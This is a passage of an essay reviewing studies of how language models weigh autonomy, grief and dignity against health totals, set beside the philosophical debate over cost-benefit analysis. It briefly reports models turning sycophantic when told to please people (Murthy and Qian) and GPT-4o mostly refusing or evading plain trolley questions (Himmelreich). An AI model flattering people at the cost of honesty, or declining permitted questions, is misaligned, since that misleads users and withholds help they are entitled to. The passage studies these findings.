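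The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the group's priorities than most individual physicians were. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%. This is reasonable evidence that these four neglect patients' wishes, at least by this panel's standards. The exact percentages are less certain, because when other physicians relabelled which principles each option favoured, only 2 of the 12 models kept the same full ranking of the four principles. Three of the four outliers still remained the furthest from the panel.

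The same study provides some evidence against the claim that models respond only to wording. The researchers tested three models by rewriting the sentences that described what was at stake. Paraphrasing those sentences changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers asked the same question again. Reversing the values in the sentences changed it 23% of the time. The models responded more to meaning than to phrasing, but even reversing the values usually left the recommendation unchanged.

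Older evidence comes from *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models from around 2023 and 2024. It used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire in which people rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements concern instrumental harm, such as letting innocent people die if this saves more people overall. The others concern impartial beneficence, which means promoting everyone's well-being equally, however close or distant they are.

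A sample of 282 members of the public averaged 3.31 on instrumental harm. Of the 11 models that answered these items consistently, nine were significantly more opposed to it than the public, with Gemini 1.5 Pro scoring as low as 1.53. A model that scores this way is unlikely to propose the cruellest trades in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proofs. The results on impartial beneficence fit the optimistic view less well, because strict impartiality leaves little room for the special weight that people give to a spouse or a child. Ten of the 14 models with consistent answers endorsed it more strongly than the public, who averaged 3.65. The larger models were closer to the public's average or below it, with GPT-4 at 3.64 and Claude 3 Opus at 3.13.

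In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With translations, they had 1,152 scenarios across eight languages. In one, during civil unrest, the government cancels all leave and makes people work overtime indefinitely. Eleven models responded to the scenarios, and another model scored their written answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

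All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, including everyday goods such as rest, education and cultural life, more readily than limits on civil and political rights. Freedom from torture, perhaps the clearest protection of dignity on the list, was among the rights they defended most firmly. The human comparison is too small to show whether the weaker protection of everyday goods is neglect. Four graduate students rated 20 scenarios, and most models endorsed restrictions more than the students did, but the students also differed from one another, with averages from 2.1 to 3.6.

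The language of the question also mattered. On the same scenarios, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Such differences are unsurprising if models get their values from text, which differs between languages, but they make those values harder to rely on. Instructions can also make them harder to rely on. When Samway and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to act as a staunch defender of government authority, its average score went from 2.27 to nearly 5. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. A later section covers instructions to weigh costs and benefits.

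### Goods that nobody mentions

These studies make it unlikely that language models have a general tendency to maximize health totals. They provide much less evidence about how models treat grief or dignity. A model can favour equal shares without taking bereavement into account. For example, it could recommend closing one ward in each of two hospitals, which treats the hospitals equally, without mentioning the families who visit those wards.

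The scenarios also state most of the considerations that a model would otherwise have to notice itself. Dickerson and colleagues listed the number of dependants for each patient. Samway and colleagues described the restriction on people's rights and the government's reasons for it. In practice, a hospital manager asking about a ward closure may supply only bed numbers and staffing costs.

Chandak and colleagues come a little closer to testing this, because their models explained their recommendations in their own words without being given the names of the principles. The researchers counted how many of the values at stake each explanation discussed, ignoring sentences that only repeated the facts of the case. On average, the explanations covered 86% of those values, with the two sides of each dilemma counting equally. This supports the optimistic view, but every case stated what the patient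 or a representative wanted, which is a strong cue to discuss autonomy.

The most direct evidence on whether models notice what matters morally comes from Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models and members of the public to list the morally relevant features of short scenarios. About 590 other people then judged pairs of answers, without being asked for a verdict on the dilemma. On 12 scenarios from published research, four models identified what mattered better than the public did, and the other two did about as well.

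Kilov and colleagues suspected that these scenarios made the task too easy, because the scenarios' writers had already removed irrelevant details and used words like "steal" or "lie" that signal where the moral problem is. They prepared 12 new scenarios without the loaded language and with the important features buried among trivial ones. This time three models did significantly worse than the public and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop, with judges estimated to prefer its list to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

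The comparison was demanding because the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each scenario. The models tested are also well behind current ones, which may notice more. But the result fits the worry about wording, because some models recognised a moral consideration when the text pointed to it and were more likely to miss it otherwise. Even in this study, the prompt told the models to look for morally relevant features. None of these studies tests whether a model raises an unmentioned good when the question is about something else.

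Such a test would be easy to run. Researchers could ask a model to choose between the two sets of ward rules described earlier, giving it the infection figures and QALY totals but not mentioning families. They could count how often its answers mention people dying alone. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, already has scoring rules that credit a response for identifying the key considerations and not dwelling on irrelevant ones. Hospital managers would need to answer the same question for comparison, because they might not mention families either.

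But counting mentions would not be enough, because a model could write sympathetically about relatives and still bar them from the ward to gain a single QALY. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually discussed both sides of a dilemma and then made the same recommendation nearly every time, even where physicians were split. Researchers would therefore also need to vary the QALYs at stake, as described earlier.

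## Whether grief and dignity belong on a scale at all

Varying the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) at stake can reveal how much weight a model gives to grief or dignity, but several critics of cost-benefit analysis think such things should not be given a weight at all. These critics agree that governments and hospitals often neglect grief and dignity, but they expect that putting a number on them would make the neglect worse. Defenders of the method reply that anyone who chooses between options already gives every consideration some weight, and should state it.

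Both sides can start from a case in which a cost-benefit analysis left out grief. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, partly to stop drivers from reversing over small children. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw the review of federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, reports in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that the department expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, but could put a price on benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. The standard value of a life did not include the lifelong anguish of parents who kill their own child, and the department gave this as one reason for going ahead.

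*The “Relationship Premium”* (Kimball-Stanley, 2018) argues that such effects on loved ones are distinct costs, which standard analysis ignores. The natural remedy is to count them. But Ackerman and Heinzerling, whose book *Priceless* (2004) is among the best-known attacks on cost-benefit analysis, hold that money can't meaningfully describe human life and health. If they are right, adding a figure for anguish would not fix the calculation.

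Critics make three claims that are easy to confuse, though any of them could be true without the others. One is that grief and dignity can't be measured on the same scale as money or health. Another is that people have rights that a greater total of welfare can't override. The third is that putting a price on such things is itself harmful.

### Goods with no common scale

Philosophers disagree about what "incommensurable" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some use it for goods that people can rank but can't say precisely how much better one is than another. Others reserve it for goods that people can't even rank. Either kind of good would be a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which works by adding up amounts of value.

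There may be no ranking of the hospital's two ward rules. Suppose a thoughtful manager can't say that either option A (no visitors, 100 QALYs) or option B (visits to dying relatives, 90 QALYs) is better. If the two were exactly equal, one more QALY would make A better, but the manager may be just as undecided at 101. Then no single number can represent option B's value, because it would have to equal both 100 and 101. Philosophers sometimes call such options roughly equal. Jonathan Aldred, writing about environmental valuation, concludes that rough equality is too weak a form of comparison to support cost-benefit analysis.

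The manager may instead be undecided because she doesn't know how many infections visitors would cause or what dying patients want, in which case better information might settle the matter. Sunstein treats most problems of quantification as a lack of information. But he doesn't deny that goods differ in kind, and his earlier article *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* claims outright that human goods are not assessed along a single metric.

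Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, argues that there is good reason to expect such cases in many settings where analysts use these methods. Analysts could replace the single measure with several, or keep it and accept that it will misrepresent the values involved, but Herlitz finds both responses problematic. At the hospital, separate measures would leave the manager with the choice she started with, and if she used a single measure, she would not see the difficulty.

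Incommensurability also gives dignity only limited protection. If neither barring visitors nor admitting them is better, a hospital makes no mistake either way. Incommensurability would explain why a calculation can't settle the question, but it gives no reason to decide in the families' favour. It can't hold in every case, either. Almost everyone would think it wrong to keep families from a deathbed to prevent one mild cold, so at least some comparisons between health and companionship are easy.

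### Rights and promises

A case about mourning shows that the objection from duties and rights is separate. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), Steven Kelman, a Harvard specialist in government, describes two close friends on an Arctic expedition. One falls fatally ill and asks the other to come back in ten years and light a candle on the spot. The friend promises, and nobody else knows. When the time comes, the journey would be a nuisance and benefit no one, so the costs exceed the benefits. Kelman thinks it could still be right to go.

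An analyst might try to rescue the calculation by adding the guilt the friend would feel at home. Kelman replies that this is circular, because the friend has reason to feel guilty only if breaking the promise is wrong, which is what the calculation was meant to find out. Counting guilt this way would also mean that someone who never felt guilty did nothing wrong by breaking promises.

Kelman extends the point to rights, noting that people don't do cost-benefit analyses of free speech or trial by jury. But he doesn't regard most rights as absolute. He thinks someone has to deliberate and make a moral judgement when rights conflict with each other or with the duty to make people better off.

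In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a set of replies from the same year, James DeLong objects that this judgement needs numbers. Cleaner air might save one asthmatic from having to leave a city but put 1,000 people out of work, or save 1,000 asthmatics but put one person out of work. Someone who knows only that clean air and work both matter can't tell these cases apart. Kelman can accept this, since he never claims that consequences are irrelevant. The economist Robert Solow, another respondent, grants that standard treatises on cost-benefit analysis already allow ethical principles to override its results. Both sides therefore accept that a right can override the total of costs and benefits, and they mainly disagree about how often.

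### Damage from the act of pricing

Kelman also compares cost-benefit analysis to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures, because putting a price on something can lower its value to people. Praise, for example, is worth little to someone who has paid for it. He tells of an economist who retired to a new town and complained about having trouble making friends. A colleague advised buying one. Kelman thinks declaring something "not for sale" helps protect it, because people who keep hearing its price keep reconsidering whether it is worth that much.

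The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. Love, respect and awe are different responses, and none of them is simply a strong desire. Anderson (1993) applies this to public policy in a chapter of that book, *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, arguing that treating human life and the environment only as commodities ignores the roles they properly have in public life. Grief fits her account well, because a widow who receives a payment calculated to equal her loss could reasonably feel misunderstood, however generous the sum.

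A price can misdescribe a good without harming it, for example if it stays in a file and changes nobody's attitude. The claim that pricing does harm is a prediction about how people will react, and Kelman supports it with anecdotes. Most of them concern buying and selling, which is quite different from an official estimating a value. Nobody can use a utility weight to buy a place at a deathbed. Using such weights every day might still harden hospital managers towards dying patients, but showing this would require evidence from hospitals.

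DeLong dismisses the worry as silly. He writes that he may specially value a family relationship, but the price of long-distance calls still affects how often he phones. This shows that costs influence how people treat those they love, which Kelman could accept, but not that the relationship itself has a price.

Solow offers a better reply, suggesting that Kelman read "willingness to sacrifice" wherever he sees "willingness to pay". When a health service chooses between hospital beds and preventive treatment, it gives up some lives to save others, and money is only a convenient unit. This weakens objections that are specifically about money, but Anderson's objection remains, because counting grief in QALYs still treats it as an amount.

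Other complaints in *Priceless* are about bad estimates. Ackerman and Heinzerling point out that officials infer the value of a life from the extra wages of workers in dangerous jobs, who may not know the risks or have much choice. The studies also measure what people would pay to protect themselves but not what they would pay to protect their children. Sunstein (2005) accepts much of this in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, agreeing that people's considered judgements as citizens might override what they would pay as consumers, and that poor people should not get less protection because they can afford less. An analyst could correct many of these faults and still produce a number.

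### The argument from implied weights

Sunstein's main defence is that regulators put a value on saving lives even when they refuse to state one. In *Your Money or Your Life*, his 2004 New Republic review of *Priceless*, he gives the example of carbon monoxide. A government could remove it from the air only by getting rid of the engines in most cars and trucks, so every regulator stops short of that. Where they stop implies how much they are willing to spend to prevent a death.

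Sunstein makes a similar point about arsenic in drinking water. Suppose a stricter limit would cost $900 million a year and prevent at most five deaths. A regulator who adopts it for the sake of those lives implies that preventing a death is worth at least $180 million. Sunstein thinks governments would be more consistent, and more honest with the public, if they said how much they would pay.

Butters, Calfee and Ippolito, three economists who also replied to Kelman, are more suspicious of officials. They warn that officials could disguise favours to special interests by claiming that stating the trade-off is degrading. They also argue that avoiding the calculation can lead to more deaths, because nobody notices when the same money would save more people elsewhere.

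Sunstein applies the argument to dignity. Suppose people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. He thinks it would make little sense to charge them, and that the $200 may understate how much better their lives would be. The figure also leaves out the aim of giving disabled people equal opportunities. But he insists that policymakers must still give dignity some value: "it is not possible to escape some such assignment."

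Leaving a harm out of the calculation can give it almost no weight in the decision. Few of the models in NICE's appraisals of rare-disease treatments included any figure for bereavement, and a committee that looked only at the cost per QALY would decide as if bereavement did not matter. But the camera rule had no figure for parents' anguish either, and it went ahead although its priced costs exceeded its priced benefits by at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. Officials can consider harms that are missing from the total, which software that simply maximizes the total can't do.

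### What an implied weight can show

Kelman anticipated this defence. He expects economists to say that regulators who save 100 lives at a cost of $1 billion "in effect" value a life at $10 million or more. He replies that this confuses two ways of reasoning. In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst fixes the exchange rates first and may not know the answer until the arithmetic is done. A regulator who deliberates has no exchange rate beforehand. The $10 million figure plays no part in the decision, and the regulator may learn of it only when someone else calculates it from the result.

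A hospital's visiting rules imply a limit on the value of being at a deathbed, even if the hospital chose them by tossing a coin or copied them from a nearby hospital. The implied weight is therefore no evidence that anyone compared that value with the benefits of restricting visits.

The $200 million may not even be the value of a single good. The department's reasons for the camera rule included parents' anguish, fairness to old and disabled people, and easier parking. The figure is a minimum value for all of these together, and the share for anguish can't be calculated from that one decision.

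It may also be impossible to fit a single weight to a series of decisions. Sunstein's review mentions studies in which American regulations cost from under $100,000 to hundreds of millions of dollars for each life saved. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis see this variation as a muddle that wastes lives. Ackerman and Heinzerling dispute the studies, and argue that people reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, including whether they chose the risk and whether they could control it. If so, some of the variation comes from real differences between the risks, and setting one price for every life would wrongly remove it.

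Implied weights are still useful for detecting neglect, because families suffer the same loss whether the manager calculated, deliberated or tossed a coin. But that doesn't mean the hospital should make its rules by fixing weights in advance.

### Dignity as a term and as a constraint

The alternative is to make dignity a *constraint*, a condition that an option must meet before anyone compares its costs and benefits. In a hypothetical hospital ward without curtains, nurses can wash a patient in private only by taking them to a side room, which uses time they could otherwise spend preventing falls and bedsores. The managers have three plans for the coming year. If they instead weigh dignity along with everything else, they subtract a fixed amount from a plan's score for each patient washed in view of the ward.

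| Plan | Health gain (QALYs) | Patients washed in view | Total if each counts as −0.05 | Total if each counts as −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 9.75 | 9.5 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Plan A wins narrowly at 0.05 QALYs, and plan B wins at 0.1. Plan C wins only above 0.6 QALYs, which is about seven months of healthy life.

If dignity is a constraint, and the rule is that nurses wash nobody in view of the ward, the managers reject A and B before they add anything up. They still compare costs and benefits among the plans that remain, so a new plan that gave everyone privacy and yielded 8 QALYs would replace C.

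With a constraint, the managers don't have to estimate the weight precisely. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.06 changes the best plan from A to B, and no survey of patients is likely to be that accurate. But patients also lose out under the constraint, since it yields 5 fewer QALYs than plan A.

A weight of 0.7 would also lead to plan C, so a single decision can't show which procedure the managers used. The two procedures can lead to different choices when the stakes rise. Suppose an outbreak raises plan A's yield to 60 QALYs and leaves the other plans unchanged. With a weight of 0.7, A scores 60 − 28 = 32 and wins. Under the constraint, the managers still choose C and give up 53 QALYs. Researchers could test a language model in the same way. If its answer changes as the QALYs increase, the constraint is not absolute. If its answer never changes, the model may be following a constraint,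 or its weight may be too high for the QALYs in the test to outweigh.

### When one person's dignity conflicts with another's

Sometimes no option satisfies the constraint. Suppose the side room is free for one hour and two patients need it. One needs washing, and the other is dying and wants to say goodbye to his wife in private. If the rule is that no patient may go without privacy, the nurses will break it whatever they do.

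One solution is to restrict the rule to what staff do to patients. Nurses can always avoid mocking either man, but they can't always provide a second room. Such a rule can still protect one person at another's expense. If a confused patient keeps pulling the bedclothes off his neighbour, a ban on restraining patients prevents the nurses from holding him down, and the neighbour may lie exposed.

Sunstein raises a similar problem for the precautionary principle, which Ackerman and Heinzerling prefer to cost-benefit analysis. The principle calls for action against serious threats before the science is settled, but Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. For example, banning the insecticide DDT to protect birds and people can deprive poor countries of an effective defence against malaria. A principle that forbids serious risks gives no guidance when every option carries one, and an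 absolute rule about dignity has the same problem when every option degrades someone.

The nurses still don't need to put dignity and health on one scale, because they can compare one indignity with another. They can ask how many people each option would expose to indignity, how badly and for how long, and draw lots if the claims are equal. This requires a rough ranking of indignities, but not a judgment of how many QALYs each is worth. So a constraint that protects dignity can hold however much health would be gained by breaking it, and still give way to protect another person's dignity.

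Few people would want the rule on washing to hold no matter how much health was lost by keeping it. The hospital could decide in advance to suspend the rule if keeping it would lose more than 50 QALYs, as it might in the outbreak. Sunstein could fairly call that limit an implied price. But unlike a weight on each patient, the limit doesn't change with the number of patients exposed. The managers would reject any plan that broke the rule to gain 50 QALYs or fewer, whether it exposed five patients or forty.

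Someone also has to choose the limit. Kelman would leave this to deliberation, but Butters, Calfee and Ippolito ask who would deliberate, and on whose behalf. On this ward the patients should have a say, since they would be the ones washed in view or left at greater risk of a fall.

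## What changes when a model is told to weigh costs and benefits

A hospital manager comparing ward rules usually has numbers for some effects and only words for others. A report might list one option as "100 QALYs" and the other as "90 QALYs and considerable comfort to families". Even a manager who cares a great deal about families could give their comfort little weight if people tend to favour whatever has a number. Psychologists have tested whether people do this and found fairly clear results, but the evidence on language models is much less direct.

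### How a number changes people's choices

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In most of them, participants chose between two options, each better on one attribute and worse on another. The researchers randomly varied which attribute participants saw as a number. The other appeared in words, as icons or as a bar graph, which conveyed as nearly as possible the same information as a number would.

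In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Milton, which cost $100 a night and had three stars, and Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 and had five. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Hotel Luxe was chosen by 51.6% of people when the ratings were numbers, and by 33.0% when the prices were numbers. Chang and colleagues call this shift towards the option that does better on the numerical attribute *quantification fixation*.

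The hotel result doesn't show what people would have chosen without the distortion, because everyone saw one attribute in each format. A further experiment supplied that baseline. Its 2,000 participants imagined promoting one of two engineers. The first had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the company, and the second had chances of 80% and 90%. Some participants saw phrases in place of one or both numbers, and the instructions stated what each phrase meant (e.g. "almost certain" meant 95%).

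| Chance of advancing | Chance of staying | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Number | 27.9% |
| Words | Words | 32.7% |
| Number | Words | 44.2% |
| Words | Number | 21.8% |

The first two rows do not differ significantly, so people made roughly the same trade-off whether both attributes had numbers or neither did. Mixing the formats moved their choices by 6 to 16 percentage points. When only the chance of advancing had a number, participants gave loyalty less weight than similar people did when both attributes had the same format, which comes close to neglect in the sense used here.

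The result raises a concern about the Green Book's rule on "unmonetisable" effects. An official who follows the rule leaves nothing out but still reads the kind of mixed format that shifted people's choices.

Chang and colleagues think the bias arises partly because numbers are easier to compare. To test this, they asked another 2,000 people to choose between two proposed parks, one of greater benefit to the community and the other more efficient. Some people saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, and others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92. With scores out of 100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was shown as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the gap disappeared and if anything reversed, to 72.7% when benefit was shown as a number and 78.4% when efficiency was.

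In a representative sample of 602 American adults, people who said they were more comfortable with numbers showed the bias more strongly, while their actual mathematical skill had no significant effect on it. The study did not test professional analysts, but they are presumably comfortable with numbers, so their training may not protect them.

Several other explanations failed. Participants did not seem to take a number as a hint that an attribute was important. In a choice between restaurants, 72.4% considered cost more important than travel time when cost had a number, and 76.4% did when it did not. Vague wording did not explain the bias either, since the bias persisted when the instructions translated every phrase and when the numbers were ranges. It also persisted with familiar letter grades. In Chang and colleagues' supplementary materials, 77.6% of participants in one experiment correctly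 saw that the options differed equally on both attributes.

Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the bias, because it appeared when participants had money at stake. In one task, they hired a worker and earned a bonus based on that worker's score in a trivia quiz. They earned about 6% less when only the less useful of two earlier test scores was given as a number.

Vague wording may still do harm of its own. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people lottery tickets and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one. When the chance of winning was medium or high, people who learned it in words ("likely") set lower prices than people who learned it as a number (75%). Even people who translated the words correctly did this, which Bodenberger and Thommes attributed to a dislike of ambiguity. Chang and colleagues removed the ambiguity from some of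 their experiments and still found a bias. Hospital reports rarely specify how much comfort "considerable comfort" is, so a model could give the families less weight because of both the ambiguity and the bias that remains without it.

These experiments only partly resemble cases involving grief or dignity. Every attribute in Chang and colleagues' main experiments had a score, and the researchers changed only how people saw it, whereas a bereaved family's loss may have no score. But that loss is easier to convey as a story than a row of stars is, and Chang and colleagues mention earlier research in which the story of one victim drew more empathy than statistics about many. A daughter's account of missing her father's death might therefore carry more weight against a QALY total than an icon does against a price.

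Chang and colleagues also leave open whether people underweight information that is hard to compare in addition to overweighting numbers. This hardly matters for the families, because only the relative weights affect a choice between two options that differ in two respects.

### Whether language models share the bias

No published study appears to have repeated these experiments with language models, although the design would be easy to adapt, as a later section describes. The result might not be the same, because Chang and colleagues' explanation depends on how easily people compare numbers, and a language model receives both words and digits as text.

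*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test. The researchers gave seven small, openly available models an invented risk score, described both as a series of 16 readings and as a summary in words. Each model had to predict whether the next reading would be high or low. The researchers made the two descriptions conflict, so that only one pointed to the right answer.

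All four Qwen3 models tended to rely more on the numbers. Llama and Mistral relied more on the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. Llama and Mistral were also slightly less accurate when they had only the numbers, so their reliance on text may partly reflect weaker numerical skill. Nearly all the models relied more on whichever description came last, and this effect was stronger when the text came last. If larger models behave similarly, a paragraph about families could influence the answer more when it comes after the table of QALYs than before it.

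But Carletti and colleagues tested a conflict between two claims about the same fact. The manager's problem is different, because the infections and the families' comfort are both real and she has to decide how much each matters. A model could trust numbers as evidence and still care about things that haven't been measured.

The models also often followed a forecast from an external tool even when it contradicted the data in the prompt, a finding that may be more relevant to agents. An agent that sends its options to a cost-benefit calculator might similarly accept the total over the notes it has about the families.

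Models also often fail to use numbers they know. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models would have answered more questions correctly by comparing their own figures. Instead, their answers depended heavily on which river the question named first, and to a smaller extent on how well known each river was and how closely its name was associated with words like "longest". For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these cues predicted the answers better than the models' own figures did.

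This is almost the reverse of quantification fixation, which is a good reason not to assume that models inherit the human bias. However, the figures came from the models' training, not from the prompt, where they might have had more influence. The largest models also relied more on their figures when those figures were accurate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning led models of every size to rely more on the numbers. A request to weigh costs and benefits is usually a request for such reasoning, so it could bring out a preference for numbers that a quick answer would not show.

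Research on search engines that use language models gives a hint that the models favor quantified evidence. *MillStone* (2025), which examines how readily models change their opinions, cites a finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that rewriting evidence to include statistics and quotations greatly improves its ranking. Because the finding covers quotations as well, it may apply to a bereaved relative's testimony as much as to an analyst's figures.

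### The effect of a moral instruction

Researchers have more often tested prompts that tell a model which moral outlook to adopt. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 variations on the trolley problem. In the original problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to a track where it would kill one. All ten versions of the prompt told the model that it was an ethics expert, and nine added a guiding principle, such as fairness or obedience to the law.

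The models pulled the lever 66% of the time with no added principle and 82% of the time under utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. The rate fell to 31% under loyalty to family.

These averages measure how often the models pulled the lever, not how utilitarian they were. Many of the variations are deliberately absurd, and pulling the lever doesn't always save more lives. In a choice between a cat and five lobsters, for example, the utilitarian instruction reduced the rate from 41% to 29%.

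A dilemma about friendship is more informative. The models saved a best friend rather than five strangers 81% of the time under the instruction about family loyalty, and 13% of the time under an instruction about fairness and equality. A short description of the role they were to play was evidently enough to greatly change how much weight they gave a relationship.

A hospital manager would probably not give a model any of these instructions. Telling a model to be a utilitarian is only a rough stand-in for asking it to compare costs and benefits, because utilitarianism is a moral theory and cost-benefit reasoning is a procedure. A model following that procedure can still list friendship or grief among the consequences.

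The percentages may also depend on how the questions are worded. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found that o1-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, an ordinary model. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their study with four OpenAI models and four versions of each question.

The original prompt assumed that the model knew the trolley problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time. It answered yes every time when the prompt described the situation in full, and 99% of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Most of its answers to the original prompt were refusals or evasions, so the low rate mostly reflected a tendency to avoid giving advice rather than a moral objection to sacrificing one person.

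Better wording made some models more utilitarian, but not all. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing under any of the four wordings. When a full description replaced the original prompt, endorsement rose from 2% to 71% for the reasoning model o3-mini and from 5% to 43% for o3. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, almost never told the user to push, but it called pushing morally permissible 92% of the time. Its answers are hard to interpret because it also said yes to a trolley question in which Himmelreich had swapped the meanings of yes and no.

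GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, even though the model version was the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other surrounding software, and concludes that a moral test with one prompt on one date is unreliable.

That warning applies to Ding and colleagues, who used a single template for their instructions. Rewording alone moved GPT-4o's answers by 86 percentage points, more than the 51-point gap between the utilitarian and family instructions. But that gap is an average across 14 models and 27 dilemmas, so wording is less likely to explain all of it. The instructions probably did change the models' choices in roughly the expected direction. The friendship figures are less reliable because they come from one dilemma.

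### Reasoning and group discussion

A cost-benefit prompt also encourages a model to reason before it answers. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of this reasoning in 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, which must hit one of two people or groups. A second language model sorted the reasons given for each choice. Some were consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved), and others were deontological (about duties, rights or fairness).

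Models favoured the larger group more strongly when they reasoned before choosing, even though a smaller share of their reasons was consequentialist. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), their average score was 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first and explained afterwards. About 53% of their reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned first, compared with about 62% when they explained afterwards. A reader who saw only the explanations might therefore wrongly conclude that reasoning first made the models care less about totals.

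The two results are compatible. Samway and colleagues classify the belief that all lives have equal value as deontological, but models that often mentioned it also tended to save more people. The researchers suggest that models forced to choose immediately rely more on associations with age or social status, then justify their choice by its outcomes. If so, reasoning first may have made the models less prejudiced, as when they saved five criminals instead of one doctor. This is another reason not to judge a model's priorities by the considerations it mentions.

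Training a model to reason had a similar effect on its choices. Samway and colleagues compared each of six reasoning models with the most similar non-reasoning model, and in every pair the reasoning model scored higher for saving the larger group. The biggest increase was from 0.58 to 0.87. Five of the six also gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons.

These results don't measure how much weight the models gave to grief. Samway and colleagues drew up their list of 16 kinds of reason after reading about 100 model responses, and only one, the number of dependants, refers to anyone the victims would leave behind. The dilemmas mentioned age, gender, social status and fitness but not families, so little in them prompted the models to bring families up.

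Kindness is an unmeasured good in many conversations, and there is some evidence on how reasoning models treat it. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, describe research at Harvard's Kempner Institute that uses a mathematical model of polite speech. Suppose a friend has baked an awful cake and asks what you think. The mathematical model scores each possible reply as

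w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance

where information is how much the reply tells your friend about the cake, kindness is how good it makes your friend feel, and appearance is how well it makes you come across as honest or considerate. The researchers worked out which weights best explained the replies that language models chose.

By default, reasoning models put more emphasis on appearing informative than on appearing kind. The Claude and GPT reasoning models also gave more weight to actually being informative than their non-reasoning counterparts did. When the prompt asked for an assistant that would rather make people feel good, the models shifted sharply toward appearing kind, more than people given a comparable instruction did. They then gave little weight to actually being informative or kind, a pattern that Murthy and Qian identify with sycophancy. People who want to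 be both honest and kind are more likely to compromise, for example by calling a bad cake "not amazing".

It is unclear whether the default preference for information is neglect. The human study gave every participant a goal, so it doesn't show how people would balance honesty and kindness without one. Some people may also prefer an honest opinion to a kind one, such as someone about to serve the cake to forty guests.

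Discussion between models can also change their judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how acceptable harmful actions were, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to agree. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help several others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, although for GPT-4.1 the change was clear only in groups of three. Discussion made no significant difference in dilemmas about less direct harm, such as harm caused by flipping a switch.

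Groups of people show a similar shift. In one study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, the shift came entirely from people paying more attention to consequences. The language models varied more. QwQ's groups gave more weight to outcomes in general, whereas GPT-4.1's more readily endorsed breaking a moral rule when doing so produced a better result.

### Willingness to sacrifice and the weight of grief

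Most of these dilemmas are about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and a model can become more willing to do that without giving less weight to grief. Suppose each victim in the footbridge dilemma would leave one grieving family. Pushing one person off the bridge to save five would then leave one family grieving instead of five, so giving grief more weight strengthens the case for pushing.

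The reverse is also possible. A model could refuse to push anyone, however many lives were at stake, and still recommend barring visitors from a ward to gain a single QALY, because barring visitors kills nobody. Its refusal would show that it treats the ban on killing as a constraint, but not how much weight it gives to a family's last hours together.

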